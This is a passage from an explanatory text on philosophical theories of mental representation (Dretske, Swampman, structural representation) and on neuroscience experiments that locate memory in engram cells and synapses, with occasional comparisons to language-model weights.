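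This answer has an odd consequence if pressing the lever while the light is on brings the rat food only some of the time. C would then represent only the flashes of light that were followed by food. But the rat cannot tell these flashes from the others, and it keeps pressing when no food comes, which makes sense only if it has learned about the light in general. If C instead represents whatever sets it off, then the bird's state represents monarchs and viceroys equally, and the bird can never mistake one for the other. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a mental state that both dogs and blows to the head can cause. A causal theory has to explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head".

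Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account is useful for animals but too coarse for human belief. Oedipus, for example, believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry but did not believe that his mother would be, though Jocasta was his mother. For most of the learning that laboratories study, coarse content may be enough. Different histories with monarchs can explain why one bird avoids viceroys and another does not, without our having to decide exactly what the content of the learned state includes.

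Ludwig's main objection concerns timing. On Dretske's account, C gets its function, and so its content, only by coming to cause M. By the time C represents the light, the wiring is already there, so the fact that C represents the light cannot explain how the wiring arose. Similarly, a woman may become treasurer of a club because she is good with money, but being treasurer doesn't explain why she got the post. The objection succeeds against the claim that the wiring is shaped by content that can be false. But C's earlier correlation with the light did shape the wiring. That correlation is a relation to something outside the animal, and the brick's relation to Hoboken has no comparable effect.

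Ludwig also points out that a belief isn't tied to a single movement. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, insult you back, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. In Dretske's rat, one state is linked to one movement, so the rat is more like Evans's rat, which has an aversion to a single food, than like a person. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) takes up the further complaint that Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not what role content plays in each particular act.

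### A duplicate with no history

In 1987, the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a tree in a swamp and that, by chance, the tree's molecules form an exact physical copy of him. This copy, "Swampman", walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and behaves just as Davidson would. But Swampman has never learned anything, so on Dretske's account none of his inner states has a function and he believes nothing. Many people find this absurd. Ludwig gives a first-person version, in which you become convinced that you have existed for only five minutes. You would still explain that you opened the window because you wanted fresh air.

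Dretske accepted the conclusion. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he compared Swampman to a car assembled by chance in a junkyard. If the needle of its fuel gauge does not move as the tank empties, nobody can say that the gauge is broken, because nobody put it there to show the fuel level. Davidson agreed that his double would have no thoughts. Millikan had denied in 1984, three years before Davidson, that such a double would have any beliefs, fears or hopes, because its evolutionary history would be wrong. She cites both verdicts in *On Swampkinds* (1996). A common defence is that representation is a scientific kind, so a theory of it has to fit the cases that scientists actually study, which include no swamp creatures. *What really lives in the swamp* (2025) says many philosophers regard this defence as conclusive.

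The philosopher of science Cao observes that accounts like Dretske's depend on how a system came to be and not just on how it works now. She says this fits poorly with neuroscience and psychology, where researchers posit representations freely. A researcher who finds neurons that track an animal's position will usually call them a representation of position without waiting for an account of how they came to track it.

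Swampman shows that two systems with the same present structure will behave alike in the same surroundings, whatever their histories. Someone who knows a system's structure well enough can therefore predict what it will do without knowing its history. The history explains why the structure matches things in the world. Davidson's structure matches his friends' faces because he met them, whereas Swampman's matches them by coincidence. A copy of Llama's weights on a company's server is not a swamp case, because its match also has a history. Nobody trained the copy itself, but it holds the Harry Potter book because someone trained the original and copying preserved the result. A file of random numbers that happened to equal Llama's weights would be a swamp case, and it would produce the same text.

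### Maps and models

Another view is that what a structure is about depends on how the structure is organised now. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an animal carries a "small-scale model" of the world in its head, which lets it try out actions before taking them. He pointed to Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and wheels that looks nothing like the sea. Its parts move in the same pattern as the forces that raise the tides, so turning its handle gives the height of next month's tide at a given port.

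Later writers made the idea exact. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* traces nearly all current definitions to the philosopher Robert Cummins (1989) and the psychologist Charles Gallistel (1990). A mapping f assigns to each thing in the world a part of the representing system, and for every relevant relation R in the world there is a relation R\* in that system such that

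R(a, b) if and only if R\*(f(a), f(b)).

For a road map, a and b are towns, f(a) and f(b) are the dots that stand for them, R is "north of" and R\* is "above". Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) stress that the parts need not resemble what they stand for, as long as the relations among them match. Neurons therefore need not resemble the places they stand for, just as the dots do not resemble towns.

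Matches between the relations in one structure and the relations in another are easy to find. For example, any three pebbles of different weights can be paired with three towns along a north–south road, from the heaviest pebble for the northernmost town to the lightest for the southernmost. "Heavier than" among the pebbles then matches "north of" among the towns, but the pebbles are not a map of the towns. If we can also define relations however we like, a brain or neural network with enough parts will match anything we choose. The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes this objection in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* and adds that the system often doesn't rely on even a clear match. He therefore counts only correspondences that the system exploits. On his account, a *structural representation* is an inner structure that the system uses because the relations among its parts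 match the relations among the parts of what it stands for.

Cummins used a toy car to illustrate how a stored structure can guide behaviour. The car has no sensors, but a pin joined to its steering runs along a winding slot in a card. As the car rolls forward, the card slides past the pin, and each bend in the slot turns the wheels. The car gets through a maze if the bends in the slot match those in the maze, but hits a wall if the card was made for a different maze.

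In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) propose testing whether a system exploits a correspondence between its internal structure and the world by asking whether changing how closely the two match would change how well the system succeeds. Their example is the hippocampus, a brain region with neurons called place cells, each most active when a rat is in a particular spot. Cells for nearby spots tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity matches the layout of the maze. They imagine an experiment that distorts this pattern by a known amount. If the rat uses the match, its success at finding food should fall in proportion to the distortion. They add that this relation between accuracy and success holds only within limits, since a map that copied every detail would take too much time and too many resources to use.

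Gładziejewski and Miłkowski distinguish what the rat does from whether it succeeds. The map's structure and what the rat senses determine which turns it takes, but whether those turns lead to food depends on both the map and the maze. If an experimenter alters the map and rebuilds the maze to fit it, the rat will take different turns and still find the food. This distinction answers a possible objection that the distortion changes the rat's brain, and that this change explains everything without any mention of similarity. Shea likewise holds that representing and misrepresenting explain success and failure in behaviour.

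This seems a better answer to the brick problem than Dretske's, but it is more limited than it may appear. The physical structure of a rat's brain and the input to its senses are enough to predict which way it will turn at the next junction. What the structure is about matters for judging whether the turn will help the rat reach its goal, or for explaining why a rat with that structure does well in one maze and badly in another.

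### What job does a representation do?

William Ramsey was one of the three philosophers who doubted that shared weights could hold Alice's separate beliefs. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argued that a theory that calls an inner state a representation should explain how the state serves *as* a representation and doesn't just pass effects along. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and the designer put it there for that reason. By Dretske's standard the pin has the function of indicating trigger pulls, but we can understand how it works without calling it a representation. Ramsey thought that states like the rat's C were relays of this kind. He also doubted that a network's weights tacitly represent what it has learned, since this claim often means only that the weights dispose the network to give certain outputs. He accepted maps and models as representations,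 because the system uses them as stand-ins for the things they match.

A match can cause success without being a representation. A key opens a lock because its notches fit the pins, but it doesn't represent the lock. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski exclude the key by also requiring that a structure can guide action without direct interaction with what it represents. They compare a woman who knows her route through a city so well that she simply reacts to what she sees, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing, with another who follows satellite navigation. The second woman acts on what happens inside the device, which can also plan a journey for next week. The rat's place cells seem to do something similar. They sometimes fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes while the rat is asleep or before it sets off, and researchers have suggested that the rat compares routes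 in this way.

The condition is important because a simple detector can also match its target. As a thermostat's strip cools, it bends steadily further, so the order of its shapes matches the order of the temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that this match plays no part in making the thermostat work. They imagine a strip whose shape at 33°C is closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C, and say that the thermostat would still function if each shape set the furnace correctly. Such a thermostat would need a separate response for every temperature, rather like Evans's list speaker. An ordinary one has a single contact and works only because the strip keeps bending in one direction as it cools. The match therefore seems to matter in some detectors too, and the distinction has to rest mostly on whether the system can run the structure when its target is absent.

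Artiga (2026) argues that defenders of structural representation need to show that mechanisms which use structural correspondences differ significantly from detectors, and that using these correspondences is what makes the mechanisms clear cases of representation. He doubts that the notion can meet both requirements. The examples of the key and the thermostat partly support his doubt, but neither counts against treating the planning rat as a case of representation.

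### The fly's compass

The fruit fly's brain contains a compass small enough to examine part by part. About fifty "compass neurons" are arranged around a ring, and at any moment one part of the ring is most active. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded this activity in flies walking on a floating ball inside a virtual scene. As a fly turned, the peak of activity moved around the ring. In darkness the peak still moved with the fly's turns, although errors built up, and it stayed in place when the fly stood still.

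Neighbouring positions on the ring correspond to neighbouring headings, a quarter of the way around corresponds to a right-angle turn, and a full turn brings the peak back to where it started. The heading that a position corresponds to can differ between flies, so a peak at the top of the ring may appear when one fly faces a certain landmark and when another faces away from it. As in O'Brien and Opie's account, the match is only between the relations among positions and the relations among headings.

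The ring develops without training, but the fly has to learn how its surroundings line up with the ring. Visual neurons respond to things in particular parts of the fly's view, and each can inhibit compass neurons all around the ring. In 2019, Yvette Fisher and colleagues, and separately Sung Soo Kim and colleagues, found evidence that the inhibitory synapse from a visual neuron to a compass neuron weakens when both are active at the same time. If a bright stripe appears on the fly's left while the peak is at position 3, the synapses from the visual neurons responding to the stripe to the compass neurons at position 3 weaken. When the fly later sees the stripe on its left again, those visual neurons inhibit position 3 less than every other position, so the peak settles there.

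When Fisher and colleagues altered the virtual scene, the pattern of inhibition reorganised within minutes, producing a lasting change in how the peak lined up with the surroundings. Kim and colleagues used light to activate chosen compass neurons while a fly viewed a scene, and the fly's compass kept the artificial pairing afterwards. The synapses that hold these pairings are a stored structure in the full sense, whereas the peak is passing activity. These synapses also preserve the layout of the scene, because two landmarks a right angle apart are paired with ring positions a quarter-turn apart.

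Jonathan Green and colleagues reported in 2019 that a fly on a ball will often hold a straight course for a long time. When they artificially moved the peak around the ring, the fly slowed and turned in the direction that would bring the peak back to where it had been. Because the fly had already been on course, this turn took it off course. The experiment is close to the one that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagined for rats, and it is good evidence that the fly's brain uses the position of the peak as its heading.

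Dretske's account fits the compass less neatly. The fly gets no reward for learning where the stripe is, and the new synapses correct another inner state rather than causing a particular movement. Different circuits then use that state for whatever the fly is doing. We can still give a structuring explanation, since the synapses changed because a certain view went together with a certain heading. But Dretske's theory would have to allow learning to link one inner state to another, as well as to a movement. The compass does better than a firing pin on Ramsey's test, because the peak persists when the landmark is out of sight. A sceptic could answer that in darkness the compass simply relays signals about the fly's own turning.

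Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, model how an insect with such a compass might store the location of food. Bees and ants keep a running record of their distance and direction from the nest. In the model, a set of neurons holds this record as a pattern of activity, and steering neurons turn the insect to bring the record back to zero, which takes it home. When the insect finds food, a memory neuron adjusts its 16 synapses to match the record at that moment. Later, it can subtract the stored pattern from the current one.

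Suppose food A is 3 metres east of the nest and food B is 4 metres north. With distances east and north written as pairs, the record at A is (3, 0) and the stored pattern for B is (0, 4). An insect that finds nothing left at A and recalls B gets

(3, 0) − (0, 4) = (3, −4).

The insect has to go 3 metres west and 4 metres north to bring this to zero. That takes it straight to B, 5 metres away, over ground it has never crossed. Le Moël and colleagues' simulated insects took such shortcuts, and researchers have observed real bees doing the same. In the model, the lasting synapses hold B's location because their pattern matches it, and a poor match would send the insect to the wrong place. The memory neuron is hypothetical, so the model shows how synapses could be a structural representation, but not that a bee's synapses are one.

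### Doubts about whether traces have content

The philosopher Frances Egan accepts that it is useful to describe such circuits in terms of content, but she thinks the description adds nothing to the theory of how they work. In darkness, the compass adds up the fly's turning speed over time. In her view, the theory consists of this mathematical function, called integration, and an account of how the neurons compute it. She treats "heading" as a gloss that helps us see why computing the function is useful to a fly. The same circuit could track the angle of a wheel if someone connected it to one.

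Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would answer that the fly succeeds or fails depending on whether the structure matches its heading, not the angle of any wheel. Egan can accept this and still deny that it gives the structure a single content, as the example of monarchs and viceroys suggests. Her view seems strongest on such fine distinctions. It is less convincing about the choice between heading and wheel angle, because Green and colleagues' flies turned off course in the world and no wheel was involved.

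Cao calls her own view representational pragmatism. Budding adopts it for language models in *What do language models know when they know language?* and argues that it gives clear conditions for when a pattern of activity is a genuinely explanatory representation. The main test is whether treating the pattern as a representation helps to explain what the system does. This suits artificial networks, where a researcher may have the weights but know little about the training, and may want to know whether a pattern that matches, say, the positions on a game board plays any role in the next move. The drawback is that whether a structure counts as a representation may depend partly on what we want to explain.

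In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that experience leaves lasting traces in the brain and that these traces shape what an animal does later, but they deny that the traces have any content. A state has content only if it can be true or false, or at least accurate or inaccurate, and they argue that correlation alone can't produce this. A wide tree ring, for example, correlates with a wet year but is neither accurate nor inaccurate about the weather. On their view, content arises only with shared practices such as language, in which people can correct one another.

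Hutto and Myin's view is compatible with every experiment in which removing or altering a trace changes an animal's behaviour, because such experiments show only what the trace causes. Rats that seem to try out routes before they move are a harder case. Hutto and Myin can say that the firing sequences help the rat because they resemble possible routes, without being true or false of them. Shea and other defenders of structural representation would answer that if the resemblance explains why a plan works, and a mismatch explains why it fails, then the sequences are already accurate or inaccurate in the only sense that matters. If a rat plans a route through a door that someone has since locked, Shea would say that its map was wrong, while Hutto and Myin would say that its habits no longer fitted the maze. Both sides expect the rat to run to the door and stop, so it is hard to see what experiment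 on the rat could decide between them.

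## Experiments that silence, activate and implant memories in animals

Experimenters can test whether a lasting change in the brain causes later behaviour by removing the cells that changed, or switching them on, and seeing what the animal does. Most of this work uses fear in mice. *Revolutions in Neuroscience* describes a procedure in which a mouse explores an unfamiliar chamber for a minute or two and then gets an electric shock to its feet. When it later returns to the chamber, it freezes, which is how rodents typically show fear. Neuroscientists call this contextual fear conditioning, where "context" means the surroundings. In another version, the mouse hears a tone with the shock and later freezes at the tone. Josselyn (2010) notes in *Continuing the search for the engram* that a single pairing of tone and shock produces a strong and lasting memory. Researchers usually measure the memory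 by the percentage of the test that the mouse spends frozen.

### Tagging cells during learning

Only a small fraction of the neurons in a region take part in any one memory. In the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, about 2–4% of the main cells become active when a mouse is in a given chamber. An experimenter therefore has to mark those cells while the mouse learns and control them later without disturbing their neighbours.

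In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) relied on c-fos, a gene that neurons switch on when they have recently been active. They used mice whose neurons also made a protein called tTA whenever they switched on c-fos. The researchers injected the dentate gyrus with a virus carrying the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light falls on it. This gene works only when tTA binds next to it, and the drug doxycycline prevents the binding, so no cell became sensitive to light while the mice ate food containing doxycycline. The researchers took the drug away, trained the mice, and put the drug back. The cells that had been active while the drug was absent then carried channelrhodopsin-2, and light from an optical fibre in the brain could make them fire. Controlling neurons with light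 is called *optogenetics*. Other laboratories give neurons an artificial receptor and control them with a drug that acts on it.

The tag marks active cells, but a cell can be active during learning without storing anything. Liu and colleagues usually withheld the drug for two days, so cells that fired while the mouse sat in its home cage were tagged too. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) defines an engram cell as one that is active during learning, is changed by it, and becomes active again at recall. Most studies rely on genes like c-fos to find engram cells, and the field has no universally accepted definition of one, according to the review *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*.

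Early evidence indicated that some cells do become active again. Mark Mayford's laboratory tagged neurons in the amygdala, a brain region important for fear, that were active while mice learned to fear a tone. At a test three days later, more of these neurons were active than chance would predict, and Josselyn reports that their number rose with the strength of the memory. But this is a correlation, and the cells might have been active because the mouse was afraid.

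### Killing selected cells

In *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues tested whether the neurons involved in a memory play a causal role in it. To direct the memory to neurons they had chosen, they used a virus to raise the level of a protein called CREB in a small share of neurons in the lateral amygdala. CREB makes neurons more excitable, and the group had already found that neurons with extra CREB were three times as likely as their neighbours to be active after fear training or a memory test.

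The group killed these neurons with diphtheria toxin, which normally doesn't harm mouse cells because they have no working receptor for it. The mice carried a monkey gene for the receptor, with a stretch of DNA in front that kept it switched off. The virus supplied an enzyme that cut out this stretch. Injecting the toxin after training killed only the infected neurons.

After weak training, mice with extra CREB in some neurons remembered the tone better than usual, and killing those neurons removed the entire advantage. After strong training, the extra CREB made no difference to memory, but killing the neurons still impaired it. Other mice received a virus with the enzyme but no extra CREB, so the toxin killed a similar number of neurons at random. These mice kept their memory, as did mice that lacked either the enzyme or the toxin. Josselyn and Tonegawa add that mice that had lost the memory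 could learn a new fear task, so the amygdala as a whole still worked.

Lashley had found that memory loss in his rats depended on how much tissue he removed, not on where it came from. In this experiment both groups lost the same amount, and the outcome depended on which cells died. This is good evidence that the memory needed those cells, but weaker evidence that they stored it, since killing cells that only relayed the signal could have had the same effect. The new learning counts against the idea that the dead neurons were the only route by which a tone could cause fear, although the surviving neurons may have formed a new route. The researchers had also made the chosen neurons unusually excitable, and a memory in an untreated brain may depend less on so few cells.

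### Switching the cells on

Liu and colleagues tried to activate a memory instead of silencing one. For five days they put mice in chamber A and turned the light on and off, and the mice hardly froze. They then took the mice off doxycycline and shocked them in chamber B. Finally they put the mice back on the drug and tested them in chamber A, where they had never been shocked. The mice now froze when the light came on.

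| Group | Mice | Freezing while the light was on |
|---|---|---|
| Shocked, light on one side of the brain | 12 | about 15% |
| Same, drug withdrawn for one day and not two | 5 | about 25% |
| Shocked, light on both sides of the brain | 6 | about 35% |
| Same training without the shock | 12 | no increase |
| Shocked, cells tagged with a marker that does not respond to light | 12 | no increase |
| Cells tagged in a harmless chamber, shocked in another | 5 | no significant increase |

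The first result was modest, since mice returned to the chamber where they received the shock typically freeze about 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspected that cells tagged in the home cage were interfering and that the light reached too few cells. Freezing rose when they addressed either problem, which supports their explanation.

The unshocked mice had as many light-sensitive cells as the shocked ones, so making that many dentate cells fire does not by itself frighten a mouse. Mice in the last group in the table explored chamber C while the experimenters were tagging active cells, and were shocked in chamber B after tagging had stopped. The light therefore activated cells for a harmless place in mice that had been shocked in another, and the mice did not freeze. The cells active in B and C overlapped no more than chance would predict.

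The light carried no information about chamber B. Every tagged cell received the same 20 pulses per second, so any difference between the groups had to come from which cells responded and what they were connected to. Liu and colleagues did not need to know what any single cell represented, because the mouse's experience had selected the cells. They could predict the freezing from where the mouse had been when the cells were tagged.

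Activating these cells was enough to produce the behaviour, but that does not show that the behaviour requires them. Liu and colleagues point out that other parts of the hippocampus probably form engrams of the same chamber and might set off the fear without the dentate gyrus. Madroñal, Delgado-García and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid erasure of hippocampal memory following inhibition of dentate gyrus granule cells*, found that retrieving a memory did not require the main cells of the dentate gyrus. A later paper, *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed...*, also supports the idea that several stores work together.

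### Fear of a place where nothing bad happened

If tagged cells represent a chamber, activating them during a shock should make a mouse fear that chamber, even if the shock happens elsewhere. Ramirez and his colleagues tested this in *Creating a false memory in the hippocampus* (2013). They tagged dentate cells while mice explored chamber A, where nothing unpleasant happened. The next day they shocked the mice in chamber B while using light to activate the cells tagged in A. When the eight mice returned to A without the light, they froze more than six control mice whose tagged cells did not respond to light. The eight mice did not freeze in chamber C, which was new to them.

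A second experiment ruled out the possibility that the mice feared any place they had seen before the shock. This time the mice visited both A and C beforehand, and the light activated only the cells from A. The mice then froze in A but not in C. Mice that had the same training without light did not show this fear of A. When the experimenters tagged the cells from C instead, the mice froze in C but not in A.

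The false memory also weakened the real one. Mice that had received light during the shock froze less in chamber B, where the shock had happened, than mice that had received no light. They froze more in B when the light was turned on. The experimenters compare these mice to animals that get two warning signals at once and learn less about each.

The mice also showed fear by avoiding a place. The experimenters tagged the cells that were active in one of two connected chambers, then activated those cells while shocking the mice elsewhere. When eight of these mice could choose between the two chambers, they avoided the one whose cells had been tagged, while the controls divided their time evenly. Stimulation of motor circuits can hardly explain this, because the mice were not being stimulated when they chose. The sight or smell of the chamber now led them to avoid it.

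The same procedure failed in CA1, a part of the hippocampus that receives signals indirectly from the dentate gyrus. About 30% of the active cells in CA1 were the same in chambers A and C, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus, so the CA1 cells may not have been specific enough to one chamber. But the rate of the light pulses may have been the problem instead, since *Brain-wide mapping* reports that later studies recalled memories from CA1 more effectively with four pulses a second than with twenty. Failing to produce a memory by stimulating a region is therefore weak evidence that the region has no engram.

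Mice in the false-memory experiment had visited chamber A. In *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) replaced both a smell and a good or bad event with light stimulation of the brain. For the smell, they stimulated a single cluster in the brain's smell centre, which receives signals from one type of receptor neuron in the nose. According to The Scientist, these neurons normally respond to acetophenone, which smells like oranges. For the good or bad event, they stimulated one of two pathways into a region called the ventral tegmental area, one producing reward and the other aversion. After training with the aversive pathway, mice that had never smelled acetophenone avoided it.

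The artificial memory behaved like a natural one in several respects. It formed only if the experimenters paired the two kinds of stimulation during training. The animals responded specifically to the one smell, and they avoided it or were attracted to it depending on which pathway the experimenters had stimulated. Expressing the memory also required activity in the basolateral amygdala, as expressing a natural memory does.

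Vetere and colleagues supplied the signals that an experience would have supplied, and the mouse's brain then made its own lasting changes through normal learning. The experimenters did not have to know what those changes were, so the word "implanting" may suggest more than they did. Writing a memory directly would mean setting the connections between neurons, as researchers set weights when they edit a fact in a language model.

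### When the cue fails but the light works

Suppose a trained mouse no longer freezes in the chamber where it received a shock. The memory may be gone, or the chamber may have stopped bringing it back. In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving mice a drug that blocks the production of new proteins immediately after fear training. The next day these mice froze much less in the training chamber than mice that had received an injection of salt water. When light activated the tagged dentate cells, however, the drugged mice froze about as much as the others. Josselyn and Tonegawa call such a trace a *silent engram*, one that artificial stimulation can reactivate but natural cues cannot. (The drug also prevents much of the usual strengthening of synapses, so the result bears on what kind of physical change holds a memory.)

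Ordinary forgetting can work similarly. Mice, like people, lose most memories from infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers tagged dentate cells in mice that received shocks at 17 days old. When the mice were adults, at 63 days, shining light on those cells made the mice freeze in a different chamber. Mice with just as many tagged cells but no shocks in infancy did not respond. In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, activating the original cells restored memories of objects that mice had naturally forgotten, and so did a brief reminder before the test. The reminder's effect suggests that natural events, like light, can restore a forgotten memory.

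These experiments are a problem for the view that knowledge is a disposition to behave. In the training chamber, an amnesic mouse behaves like an untrained one, yet it retains something from the training. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that the mouse has stored the information but cannot access it, as they say of the driver who forgot that the bridge was closed. A dispositionalist can reply that the mouse is still disposed to freeze when light falls on certain cells. But people who call belief a readiness to act hardly have this disposition in mind, and it seems more natural to explain it by a stored structure.

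A study by Yi Zhong's group, published in *Neuron* in early 2026, suggests that learning may itself recruit cells for forgetting. According to Tsinghua University's announcement of *Identification of an engram ensemble mediating memory forgetting in the dentate gyrus* (2026), the group found two sets of cells in the dentate gyrus of mice. Neurons in one set switch on c-fos during learning, and reactivating them promotes recall. The other set depends on a different activity gene, Npas4, and reactivating it drives forgetting. Making the forgetting cells more active reduced reactivation of the remembering cells, and making them less active increased it. What the mouse recalls would then depend on the balance between the two sets.

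The group concludes that the learned information stays intact while this balance shifts. If so, "forgetting" here means a failure to retrieve, as in Ryan's mice, and "forgetting cells" could equally be cells that suppress a memory's expression. The group also links memory problems in mouse models of Alzheimer's disease and autism mainly to faults in the forgetting cells. Either way, not every cell active during learning helps bring the memory back, so tagging both sets of cells together could produce a weak effect even when the memory is strong.

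### Adding to an existing memory

A mouse that has learned where objects are in a chamber may later have to learn that one has moved. The Euronews article *Scientists uncover how the brain adds new information to an existing memory* (October 2026) reported on Spanish research into how the hippocampus protects old memories while storing new details. The original paper, *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability* (Pérez-Montoyo, Caramés and colleagues, 2026), is about a type of inhibitory neuron that limits how many dentate cells can be active at once.

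The researchers gave these inhibitory neurons artificial receptors, so that a drug could make them less active in some mice and more active in others. The mice explored a chamber with two identical objects. By the next day the researchers had moved one object, and a mouse that remembered the old layout would spend more time exploring it. Reducing inhibition during the first exploration made mice better at noticing a move of 15 centimetres. Increasing inhibition made them miss that move, but they still noticed one of 20 centimetres, so they had formed some memory of the layout. The same mice noticed a move of only 10 centimetres when the drug had reduced inhibition, but missed it when they had received salt water. Giving the drug after the exploration, or just before the test, made no difference.

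A computer model by Pérez-Montoyo and colleagues suggests why a brain would not keep inhibition low all the time. Stronger inhibition let a smaller percentage of the model's memory cells fire. Under weak inhibition, a small change in the input produced a very different pattern, so the model could tell similar layouts apart. But its stored patterns were also easier to disturb, especially after it had learned many of them. Strong inhibition kept the patterns stable but made it hard for the model to tell similar inputs apart. The researchers report that experiments in mice confirmed this trade-off.

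The two-weight network had the same difficulty when learning a third fact spoiled the first two. Because the drug acted on inhibitory cells and not on cells tagged during learning, the study provides evidence about how separately a brain stores similar experiences, but doesn't identify the cells that store any one of them.

### Does the light bring back a memory?

The freezing that follows stimulation of tagged dentate cells depends on earlier learning, so it is not an inborn reflex. Josselyn and Tonegawa cite an experiment in which researchers silenced CA1 during training, which prevented learning. Light on the tagged dentate cells then produced no freezing, although the mice had received the same shocks. A sceptic may still suspect that the light only activates a path that ends in freezing and that the mouse recalls nothing, but must then explain why the path exists only in mice that have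 learned something.

In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026) tested the sceptic's view more closely. Their method tags a neuron only if it is active while they shine blue light on it, so they could tag cells in CA1 for a few seconds at a time. They divided fear training into four parts and used different mice for each: before the shock (12 mice), during the shock (8), while the mouse was frozen (14) and while it was not frozen after the shock (8). The next day, in a neutral chamber, only cells tagged during the shock or during freezing made the mice freeze.

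This could just mean that any cells active during pain or freezing can also cause freezing. To test this, the researchers tagged cells active during a shock in mice that were shocked the instant they entered the chamber, before they could connect the shock with the place. They also tagged cells active while mice froze at a threat overhead, an instinctive reaction that leaves no fear of the chamber. Neither set of cells produced freezing the next day. The effect therefore requires cells that took part in learning about a place.

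They then silenced tagged cells while mice were back in the training chamber. This reduced freezing only when the cells had been tagged during the shock or during periods of freezing. The groups were small (four mice for the shock cells and six for the freezing cells), but the CA1 cells that were enough to produce the fear in the first experiment were also needed for its full expression.

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that learning connected the cells for chamber B to fear, and that the light now uses that connection. Confining the effect to one chamber's cells does not answer this, because a learned connection would be just as specific. Stronger evidence comes from tests that don't rely on freezing or on light at the moment of action, such as the one in which mice avoided one of two chambers. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, mice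 had weak training that they could no longer recall one day later, but light on the tagged cells at that point made them explore a moved object more than an unmoved one. This is hard to explain as a fixed response, because the mice had to choose between the objects, and the right choice depended on the old layout.

Freezing is good evidence that a mouse has learned that a place is dangerous, but these tests cannot show whether the mouse has anything like a recollection of what happened there. A man bitten by a dog as a small child may tense up whenever he hears barking, without recalling the bite. He has learned something that affects what he does, but most people would hesitate to call it remembering.

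The experiments also leave open where the information sits. Killing, silencing or activating a cell affects everything about it, including its connections and its interior, so the results don't show which of these changed. The information may also lie in how cells fire together. When Pouget and colleagues recorded CA1 during natural recall, the shock and freezing cells were no more active than the others, even though only they could drive the fear when stimulated. The freezing cells differed in that pairs of them still tended to fire at the same time. The cells in an engram can also change. *Dynamic and selective engrams emerge with memory consolidation* reports that some neurons in the dentate gyrus drop out and others join as a memory consolidates, so cells tagged on the day of learning may be only some of the cells a mouse uses later.

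## Evidence on which physical change in the brain holds a memory

A neuron involved in learning changes in several ways at once. Some of its synapses grow stronger, new ones form, different genes switch on, and the cell may start to fire more or less easily. To find out which change holds the memory, researchers therefore have to alter one and leave the others unchanged. Most neuroscientists since Hebb have expected it to be the change in synapses.

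### The case for synapses

Some of the oldest evidence comes from *Aplysia*, the sea slug whose gill reflex served as a test of Dretske's account. A shock to the tail makes the slug pull in its gill harder at any touch, a simple kind of learning called *sensitisation*. The effect of a single shock soon fades, but repeated shocks over several days can make it last for weeks. Eric Kandel and his colleagues found that after sensitisation, the slug's sensory neurons release more of the chemical that excites its motor neurons. In the 1980s, Craig Bailey and Mary Chen found that after long training these neurons had about twice as many terminals, the swellings that release the chemical. The extra terminals lie on the path from touch to movement, so they probably strengthen the reflex, but they could still be the result of some other lasting change inside the neurons.

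Changing the synapses directly is a better test. In 1973, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that short bursts of fast stimulation strengthened synapses in the rabbit hippocampus for hours. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation, or LTP. Slow stimulation can weaken synapses, which is called long-term depression. In 2014, Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues used both to remove and then restore a learned fear in rats. They made the neurons that carry sound signals to the amygdala sensitive to light, then paired light on those neurons with shocks, using the light in place of a tone. Afterwards, the light alone made the rats press a lever for a reward less often, a sign of fear. Slow stimulation of the same pathway removed this effect, and fast stimulation brought it back without another shock.

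The experiment shows that the strength of this pathway controlled the fear. It is weaker evidence that the pathway stored the memory, because weakening and then restoring a pathway that only relayed a memory stored elsewhere would also remove and restore the fear. The memory was also very simple, since one pathway either led to fear or did not.

Akiko Hayashi-Takagi, Haruo Kasai and colleagues (2015) targeted individual synapses. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on *dendritic spines*, small bumps on the branches where a neuron receives signals, and a spine usually swells when its synapse grows stronger. The researchers designed a protein that collects in recently enlarged spines and makes them shrink under blue light. After mice learned to balance on a turning rod, shrinking the spines that had just grown in their motor cortex disrupted the skill, but shrinking spines that had grown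 in the same part of the cortex during a different movement task did not. The effect depended on which spines the researchers shrank and not just on how many, as it had depended on which neurons Han and Josselyn killed.

Fear memories show a similar pattern. In *Synaptic Potentiation of Engram cells is Necessary and Sufficient*, Cardozo, Sousa and colleagues report that learning to fear a chamber strengthened synapses specifically onto engram cells in the mouse amygdala. The strengthening lasted at least a week, disappeared when the mice learned that the chamber was safe, and was needed for full recall. Older memories seem to involve other synapses. In *Neocortical synaptic engrams for remote contextual memories*, Lee, Kim and colleagues found that connections between engram cells in the prefrontal cortex grew stronger as a fear memory aged.

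### Do engram cells wire together?

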